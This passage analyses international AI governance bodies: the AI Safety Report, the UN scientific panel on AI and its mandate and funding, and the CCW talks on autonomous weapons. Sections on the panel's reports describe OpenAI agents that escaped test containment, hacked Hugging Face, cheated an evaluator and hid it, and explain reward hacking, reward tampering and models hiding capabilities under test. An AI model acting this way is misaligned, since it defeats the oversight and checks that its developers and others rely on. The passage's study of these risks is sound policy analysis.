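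Figures for how long AI systems can work alone are also hard to compare. The October update gave leading systems a time horizon of over two hours on certain programming tasks, based on a 50% success rate. Four months later, the second report put the length of tasks that agents could "reliably" complete at about half an hour, apparently by a stricter standard. A reader who saw only the headline figures could easily have concluded that AI systems were getting worse when they were improving rapidly.

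### Updates for a report that ages within months

OpenAI's o3 results came too late for the first full report, so Bengio added a chair's note. He wrote that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and that the new results were relevant to loss of control and other dangers. The note was a quick response, but it did not include a new assessment by the whole team.

The Key Updates were a more systematic remedy. In the foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes occurring within weeks. According to the update, the time horizon at 50 per cent success had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours over the preceding year, doubling about every 4.4 months. The second report cited a slower average doubling time of seven months, measured since 2019.

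The schedule was uneven, however. Nine months passed between the first report and the first update. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they would have grown about 2.4-fold in that gap, and if they doubled every four months, about 4.8-fold. Then two updates and a full report came out within about four months. The updates also covered only selected topics, so the November one left out loss of control. Governments can learn about a striking new result from an update, but someone tracking a slow risk also needs to know when little has changed. A short section in every update that repeats the same few measurements would make this easier to see.

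### One government and one chair

A critic could say that the arrangement depends too much on Britain and on Bengio. The British government commissions the report, employs most of its secretariat and owns the copyright. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text and holds strong public views about AI risk. A defender could reply that the writers have full discretion over the content. Bengio said in the forewords to both the interim and the first full report that it had been important that Britain agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

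The published reports are broadly consistent with that. The host institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute between the two full reports, but the second report kept the section on loss of control. It did drop several subjects that a security-minded government might have considered secondary, including bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio said the scope was narrowed because a careful review is most valuable where scientific uncertainty is greatest. Either his reason or the host's priorities could explain the change, so it does not show whether the host had any influence.

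Outside scrutiny also broadened. All five organisations thanked for comments on the interim report were based in Britain, while reviewers of the first full report included 14 companies and civil society groups from as far apart as New Zealand and Türkiye. But the interim report ended with a section headed "Differing views", and the contents pages of later editions list no such section. Disagreements now appear in the main text, where the writers and the chair control the wording.

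Bengio's own statements suggest that the report reflects more than its chair's opinion. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. He called this "an unprecedented threat". The February report is much more guarded. Part of the difference must come from events in the seven months between the two. But the report also has to satisfy over 100 contributors and makes no policy recommendations, while a speaker can urge governments to act. Governments therefore received the bluntest warning outside the process they had set up to inform them.

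The writers have full discretion over the text of an edition once Britain has commissioned it, but they cannot decide that there will be another edition or keep a secretariat in place between editions. If Britain lost interest, it could end the series. For a slow risk, this limit matters more than any influence over wording.

### Dividing the work with the UN

Sharing the task could reduce this dependence. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed dividing the work between this report and a UN process. Bengio and colleagues moved in that direction with the second edition, which they limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN AI Panel, which looks at AI's effects more broadly.

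Dividing the work between two bodies has clear advantages. A small group of specialists can revise a narrow report faster than a body that must also cover jobs, culture and human rights. Governments that distrust a British-run process may accept findings from the UN, and if either body closed, the other would still have some record of the evidence. However, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes that Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not fully independent.

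The drawback is that each body may leave a difficult subject to the other. Loss of control is a risk from frontier AI, so a strict division would assign it mainly to the Safety Report. The subject that most needs observation over many years would then depend on a report with no permanent home and, as far as is publicly known, no commission for its next edition.

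## The UN scientific panel on AI: three-year terms and a review in 2027

The UN AI Panel, like the Safety Report, has covered loss of control. It discussed the subject in its first report, in July 2026, and published a separate brief on it in September, seven months after the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. This seems to show that experts on short terms can take up a slowly emerging risk early, though the panel's design may not be the best explanation for its warning. The brief followed a dramatic incident at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also chairs the Safety Report.

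### From an advisory body to a panel

The panel grew out of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an even shorter-lived group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Its experts finished their work in September 2024 with the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Their first recommendation was to create a group of scientific experts on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Within days, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, to create such a group.

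The advisory body supplied both this recommendation and an argument for it. In its July report, the UN AI Panel cites *Governing AI for Humanity* for the premise that the UN is the leading global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. The panel follows the IPCC model only in part. It reports every year and needs no government's approval, whereas governments approve the summary of each IPCC report.

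More than 17 months passed between the advisory body's final report and the panel's first meeting on 3 March 2026. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow more than fivefold over such a period. Governments would risk another such gap if they let the panel end before agreeing on a successor.

### Four pages of terms

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's mandate. It provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

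The panel must publish one report a year and may add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. Its reports should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. It reviews existing research, so it depends on tests that other people run. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution as a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and a United Nations transcript records one such briefing.

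The panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI, so they cannot cover every loss of control. If an army could no longer stop one of its autonomous weapons, that would be a clear loss of control but would fall outside the panel's mandate. The panel applied the limit strictly in July, when it also excluded the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

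### A review before the members' terms end

The Assembly did not give the panel a fixed end date. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the continuation of the panel's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which starts well before the members' terms end.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the 40 members |
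| May 2027 | The panel presents its next annual report in New York |
| September 2027 | The 82nd session opens |
| September 2028 | The 82nd session ends |
| February 2029 | The members' three-year terms end |

Any decision during the session will therefore come between 5 and 17 months before the members are due to leave. The word "may" leaves open what happens if governments decide nothing. It could be read to mean that the panel continues and the Assembly only has to appoint new members in 2029, or that the terms of reference lapse. The panel describes itself as a standing mechanism, which fits the first reading better, but a government that wanted to close it could argue for the second. Paragraph 12 also covers both the panel and the Dialogue, so a dispute over the Dialogue could delay a decision on the panel.

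An early decision would rest on little evidence. When the session opens, the members will have served 19 of their 36 months and, if they keep to their schedule, published one preliminary report, one annual report and a few briefs. A late decision would leave little time to select members. The first selection took more than five months, from the resolution in late August 2025 to the appointments in February 2026. If governments continued the panel only at the end of the session, they would have about five months to repeat the process. All 40 terms also end at once, and the resolution has no rule on whether members may serve again, so the 2029 panel might include nobody who wrote the earlier reports.

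### Money and staff

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions and disclose them.

In the July report, the panel's secretariat thanked four donors for money and help in kind, and acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. But the report does not give any amounts, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* pointed out. It also does not state how long the support will last or whether the donors earmarked it. Readers of the report therefore cannot tell whether the panel's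 work could continue if one of the four withdrew its support.

The report lists 21 people who ran or supported the secretariat. Nine work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, including the coordinator, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, and two people who handle fundraising and logistics. The other 12 come from elsewhere in the UN system, including UNESCO, the telecommunications agency ITU and the UN University. To protect the panel's independence, three editors from the university answer to the panel on the content of its texts and to their employer on administrative matters.

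Governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to Gill's office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, according to Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. The agencies often fight over mandates because they compete for a shrinking pool of donations. The July staff list looks like a compromise, with people from many agencies working under the office that governments had hoped to keep in a smaller role.

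### Loss of control in the July report

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers topics ranging from farming to child safety. It has no chapter on loss of control, but the panel discussed the subject several times. In the executive summary, the panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

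The panel went into most detail about agents, AI systems that can plan and act with little supervision. It found that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom. Current oversight is poor at detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, or that recognises a test and hides what it can do. The panel also linked the risk to the automation of AI research. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. If this speeds up progress, people may have to control systems that can outsmart them.

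The report came out on 1 July. Le Poidevin's Reuters story that day led with the warning that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The OpenAI incident was not yet public, so the panel had taken up the subject without a scandal to prompt it.

However, the panel did not single out loss of control for further work. Its plans for thematic briefs mentioned the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance, but not loss of control. The panel said this list was incomplete. It also left loss of control out of its seven examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, although elsewhere in the report it called keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.

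The July report also provides a baseline for measuring change. One chart shows the time horizons of leading AI systems doubling every 6.6 months over the long run and every 4.6 months since October 2024. The panel adapted it from the research group Epoch AI, which had used METR's measurements. A later panel with entirely new members could extend the same line as long as METR kept measuring, so continuity in this part of the work depends on measurements kept outside the UN. The report has no comparable chart for loss of control itself.

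### The breach at Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September 2026 thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

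The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a 21 July entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They did not steal customer data. OpenAI and Hugging Face both strengthened their safeguards afterwards.

The panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination and that had now come together outside a laboratory: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough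 to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so.

The panel's main conclusion is that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. A more capable system with the wrong goals can be better at finding loopholes and concealing its actions. The brief explains how training can produce such goals. In reward hacking, a system learns to score well without doing what its developers intended, and in reward tampering it interferes with the scoring itself. The panel also noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for having an international body collect information about incidents.

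The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others dismiss it as highly unlikely, but it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It described practices that aviation and other high-risk industries already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. In keeping with its mandate, it made no recommendations and left the choice to governments.

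This caution is reasonable for a body whose members disagree. But without an estimate, or even a count of its members' views, a reader in 2029 will not know whether the panel has become more worried.

The definitions of loss of control cause a similar problem. The panel counts any failure of reliable control, while the second Safety Report counts only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach could arguably count as a mild loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the Safety Report's, although Bengio had a leading role in both.

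### The event, the chair and the design

The incident almost certainly explains the timing of the brief. In July the panel had no plans for a brief on loss of control, but two months after the incident became public, it published its first brief on that subject. If OpenAI's agents had stayed within their test environment, governments would probably have received a brief on something else. The incident cannot explain the July warnings, but they were a small part of a long report.

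There is also good evidence of Bengio's influence. On 20 February 2026, eleven days before the panel first met, he told a session on the Safety Report that autonomous agents with access to credentials and the internet were a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). A year earlier, he had presented the first Safety Report in Paris, which led to headlines such as Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The three conditions in the September press release closely match those in the second Safety Report.

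But the other members helped to elect Bengio when his views on AI risk were well known, along with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The July report represents a broad consensus among all 40 members. It is also more guarded than Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council two days later. His colleagues, or the need to agree on a text with them, may have held him back.

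A UN Scientific Advisory Board also warned, in a brief published by the United Nations University, that deception by AI systems can lead to loss of control. However, the brief is not fully independent evidence, because its reading list includes the first Safety Report and another paper by Bengio.

The panel's freedom to publish briefs between annual reports, without government approval, probably helped. If it had been limited to annual reports, its assessment of the incident would have had to wait until May 2027. If governments had needed to approve the text, they might have delayed or weakened it. This freedom has little to do with the length of the members' terms, and a permanent panel that had it could have published the same brief on the same day.

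The first year is also weak evidence of whether the prospect of renewal makes experts more cautious, because the panel published the brief a year before the session at which governments may decide its future. The report due in May 2027 will be a better test, since it will reach governments about four months before that session opens. If the panel repeats its warnings then, in a year without a new scandal, its mandate will deserve more of the credit. Bengio's influence would be easier to judge if the panel had a different chair and comparable evidence.

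### The missing rules of procedure

Governments left much of the panel's working method undecided. According to Oweke, they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. They did not settle how the panel would define its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest and how experts prepare reports. The Council on Foreign Relations article also points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. This includes the brief on loss of control, which the panel released as an "advance unedited version".

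Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the older panels' rules make their work slow and difficult. IPBES takes about three years to complete an assessment, and Oweke acknowledges that the politics of climate change have made approval at the IPCC increasingly difficult. A report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date on publication. The AI panel also has some protection already. It stated in its September press release that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

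The panel could work quickly and still write down how it chooses subjects, handles disagreement and revises earlier findings, without giving governments a vote on the text. Written rules would matter most when the membership changes, because new members could otherwise struggle to tell whether a change in the panel's conclusions came from new evidence or from a different way of working.

### Employers and donors

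The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their service, but it does not require the UN to publish those disclosures. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

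Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, he reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

One reply is that a panel without industry experts would know less about its subject. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN AI Panel, and much of the relevant expertise is inside them. Members must also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel's first brief examined a failure at OpenAI, one of the companies in Ahmed's headline, which also counts in its favour.

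Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising for AI companies because they make the products seem extraordinarily powerful. On that view, an alarming brief does not prove independence. The panel could answer the more ordinary suspicions by publishing how much its donors gave, any conditions they attached, and its rules on when a member must stay out of a discussion.

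### Who is responsible for an agent's actions

Salvaggio's main objection, published in July, was to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored "designed to operate" in its 2024 AI Act. The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio warned that governments would carry this omission into their policies.

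The rest of the July report is less one-sided. The panel wrote that harm comes mainly from design and deployment decisions, more than from individual outputs, and that private firms make many of the important choices about training data and safeguards. Salvaggio quoted the line about design decisions but thought much of the report undermined it. His objection matters for loss of control because a system's goals depend partly on what its developers chose to reward.

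Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar criticism of the September brief. They argued that the agents at OpenAI had done what people built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits. They saw this as a failure of security and oversight for which the law can hold a company liable without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

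Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's language. The brief says that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, and the agents called this a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues regard such messages only as plausible text, not as evidence of what an agent intended.

The panel had anticipated part of this. The brief contains a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" describe observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". It also discusses civil liability and the difficulty of applying it when causes are unclear or losses are too large for one firm to cover. The press release called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. Even if the agents' messages reveal nothing about motives, there is still a record of what they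 did, including the restrictions they bypassed and the systems they compromised.

The same incident can involve both poor security and misaligned goals. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they question how much one case can show. To treat the breach as part of a trend towards loss of control, the panel will need to know how often agents behave this way when companies have secured their systems properly. It will also have to count the cases in which an agent could have broken out and did not.

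### American opposition and the coming vote

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the opposition of the United States, which could not block the decision because no government has a veto in the Assembly. Guterres called the decision a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", as Euronews (2026) reported. The panel still includes two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Two is the maximum for any country, and China and Germany also have two each.

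The opposition could still limit what the panel learns. Most leading AI developers are American, and the panel cannot require them to disclose anything. It could write its brief on the Hugging Face incident partly because OpenAI had published its own account. If a future incident stayed secret, or if the US government discouraged companies from cooperating, the panel would have much less to review.

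In the review at the 82nd session, a greater threat to the panel's independence could come from governments that support it. During the original negotiations, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a link to the panel for giving administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members, enough to win even a two-thirds majority if it stays united. It could continue the panel and change its terms at the same time, which would make the panel's future more secure but remove some of the freedom that let it publish the September brief within two months.

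## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: a decade of renewed mandates

The UN AI Panel is not allowed to study military AI, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. These weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks were informal for the first three years. Since 2017, governments have met as the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), the longest-running international body on AI with short mandates.

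The group's work differs from that of the Safety Report or the panel because its members are government delegations that negotiate wording. Its mandate does not require them to count incidents or repeat a measurement, but they can carry agreed text from one term to the next. "Control" also has a narrower meaning here than in debates about advanced AI. It mostly concerns whether a person decides on a particular attack and can still stop it.

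### Consensus and unpaid dues

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agenda, a report or a renewal. A government that dislikes the group's direction can, instead of closing it, withhold agreement until the others accept a narrower mandate. The parties have renewed the group seven times since they created it in 2016 and have never let it lapse.

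The parties pay for the meetings through assessed contributions. The group was due to meet for the first time in August 2017, but the UN cancelled the session because several governments had not paid their dues. The group met that November instead, for five days. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), gives an estimate of $348,700 for ten days of meetings, or only about $2,700 per party if all paid the same. Yet the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) schedules the next year's sessions "subject to available resources" and recalls an earlier appeal for governments to pay what they owed.

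They also struggled to find anyone to chair that 2025 meeting. Uganda's deputy ambassador agreed to do it on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Varella wrote that it also seemed hard to find a chair for the CCW's review conference in November 2026, and was not surprised, because some governments had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules or blocking observers. The expert group's mandate ran until 2026, so it did not need renewal at the 2025 meeting. A group with a one-year mandate would have had to seek renewal at a half-hour meeting with no general debate.

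### Five periods of work

The group has met every year since its creation, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but its mandates have varied in length.

| Years | Mandates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | three of one year | eleven guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | one of two years | no agreed recommendations on substance |
| 2022–2023 | two of one year | a thin report, then a short list of limits on use |
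| 2024–2026 | one of three years | agreed elements of an instrument |
| 2027–2028 | one of two years | an instrument due in 2028 |

The pandemic disrupted the two-year mandate, so it is poor evidence against longer terms. There is better evidence against short terms from 2022. The GGE on LAWS (2022) reported that it did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, the first day of its second week of meetings, when half of its ten formal days had already passed.

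In 2023 the parties gave the group up to three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are the building blocks of a possible agreement. The last phrase allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to accept the same task. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Netherlands' representative to the Conference on Disarmament, calls the wording a "carefully crafted formula".

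The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for all three years. In 2024 he introduced a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. He described the method in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The group met formally for 30 days, and he thought the shared draft had helped delegations move from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions.

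### Human control in 2019 and 2026

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 repeats some of the 2019 principles almost word for word. Governments had agreed in 2019 that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, and that people must operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The 2026 report also went further than the 2019 principles, which mentioned only "human-machine interaction" that could take various forms and should ensure that any use was lawful. By 2026 the group had agreed that states should limit an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.

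The final report, though, is weaker than the chair's draft from three months earlier. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compares the two texts.

| Subject | Principles, 2019 | Draft, June 2026 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | human-machine interaction | human judgement and control | control and human judgement |
| Understanding the system | not covered | predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | use and anticipated effects can be understood |
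| Substantial changes to targets or mission without human approval | not covered | not allowed | not covered |
| Number of autonomous attacks | not covered | limited | not covered |

The change of word order in the first row affects the meaning. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human" to apply to both nouns, since otherwise a machine might be said to exercise the control. The deletion in the third row is the most relevant to loss of control, because it removed a safeguard against a weapon that departs from the task its operators gave it.

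Russia, India and Israel opposed the deleted passages because they found terms such as "traceability" unclear, although a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Türkiye thought absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The draft had also prohibited using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort based on the information available before an attack, and the United States thought this prohibition repeated another passage.

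Austria answered that this passage had been in the draft for a long time without any delegation objecting, but no delegation had given it final approval either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A paragraph could therefore stay in the draft through two years of meetings and still be cut in the last week, when governments that wanted a report had the most to lose from a failure to agree and those content without one could wait.

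Even the agreed definition of these weapons leaves room for dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traced how the wording changed from "functionally integrated" components to components "operating together". The chair said the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. The article questioned whether the meaning was the same, since a network of sensors could "operate together" with a weapon much more loosely, and predicted that such questions would return in later negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye put on record before the group closed its reading that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard.

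### What the November 2026 conference decided

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. It endorsed the elements and renewed the group for 2027 and 2028, but it did not open treaty negotiations. The group must "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, and its support unit is due to gain one full-time post.

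Governments disagreed about the mandate's length and purpose. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a text immediately and update it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

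The governments that most wanted binding rules therefore asked for the shortest term, while a government that opposed them asked for the longest. This counts against the view that short mandates favour delay. A negotiating group needs a deadline, and a short term with many meeting days can provide one. The compromise combined the end date in Peru's plan with the ten days a year in the American plan. That gave 20 days in total, fewer than the seven countries had wanted in a single year.

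Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposed task was scaled back during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. A Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) also mentioned hours of argument over a few words, and said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference never adopted an agenda.

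The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

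### Whether the longer mandate changed the pace

The group reached its most detailed agreement under the three-year mandate. The extra time helped because delegations could work on one draft for two and a half years without stopping each autumn to bargain over whether and how to continue. In den Bosch could also plan beyond his first ten days of meetings.

Other explanations fit the same facts, however. A chair can stay on without a long mandate, as Flávio Damico of Brazil did in 2022 and 2023. Part of the 2026 text also goes back to 2023, when the group, working under a one-year mandate, agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

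Political support grew during the same period. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. The use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East had made the subject more urgent. Governments that preferred the CCW also faced competition from the UN General Assembly, which had begun to pass resolutions on these weapons by majority vote. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia called the CCW the best platform and said that discussing the matter elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain welcomed the expert report as proof that the convention was still relevant. Both governments therefore had a reason to want some result from Geneva, whatever the length of the mandate.

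The parties had asked the group to report preferably before the end of 2025, but it used every available day of its longer term, until September 2026. The extra time did not make the main opponents accept binding rules. Its most likely effect was on the detail of the draft, and the final bargaining still took place in the last week. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained less about the length of mandates than about their purpose, telling the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate" would not solve the outstanding issues.

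### A veto that keeps opponents at the table

Critics of the process can cite the vote on 29 October 2026, when 163 countries in a General Assembly committee supported a call for the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Five opposed it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Three weeks later, under the consensus rule, the CCW's parties could not agree to "negotiate". The consensus rule gives a few states the power to weaken the work when the group adopts its report, and renewal adds to that power by giving them a second chance when the parties write the next mandate. A permanent group that needed consensus for its reports could still have lost the same paragraphs in September.

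Defenders reply that the rule keeps the main military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all took part in the 2026 work, and none of them blocked the agreed elements. Earlier campaigns left the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by separate treaties, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The Japanese report similarly argues that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

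Even a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, which weakens that argument. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had accepted the 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. A government that dislikes a future protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others negotiate it and then not join. But if it blocks the negotiations, it also prevents the others from setting a standard that might later count against its own weapons.

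The talks are easier to defend for the elements they agreed than as a route to a treaty. Opponents of binding rules accepted those elements, so other governments can hold them to the statement that responsibility never passes to a machine. Reaching that agreement meant dropping several safeguards that a majority wanted. Some observers and former officers now favour a process outside the CCW, where one government could not block the text. It might produce firmer rules by 2028, but probably without the signatures of the countries that build many of the weapons.

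## UN investigators whose mandates were not renewed

Russia has used renewal votes in the UN Security Council to end investigations. In November 2017 it blocked the renewal of an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, three weeks after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for a sarin attack that killed about 100 people. In March 2024 it did the same to a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea and had begun to look into arms transfers to Russia. By contrast, no government ended the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, since opponents of a treaty could weaken the text by taking part.

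Russia could do this alone because it has a veto as one of the Council's five permanent members. If an upcoming renewal vote makes experts timid, the effect should be visible in these two cases.

### One year to investigate nine attacks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the permanent body that oversees the treaty banning these weapons. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but had no mandate to identify the attacker. The treaty was written with wars between states in mind, according to SIPRI's *Strengthening global regimes* (2020), and responsibility is harder to establish in a civil war with several armed groups. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW together, to name those responsible.

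The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had a one-year mandate. Its three leaders took up their posts on 24 September 2015 and needed seven weeks to get it fully working, which left about ten months. At full strength it had 22 professional staff from 16 countries and voluntary contributions from 12 governments, according to its *Fourth report* (2016). The investigators chose nine attacks from 2014 and 2015 and reviewed more than 200 interview transcripts, 450 videos and 8,500 pages of documents. They reached conclusions on four of the attacks, finding that Syrian military helicopters had dropped barrel bombs that released toxic chemicals in three and that Islamic State had fired shells filled with sulphur mustard in the fourth.

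The deadline limited what the investigators could establish. In June 2016 they told the Council how long it would take to trace the chain of command and any sponsors. By October they could name helicopter squadrons at the two airbases involved, but not the officers in charge. More time might not have been enough, because the Syrian government refused to describe its command structure, citing national security.

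### Two reports before the 2016 renewal

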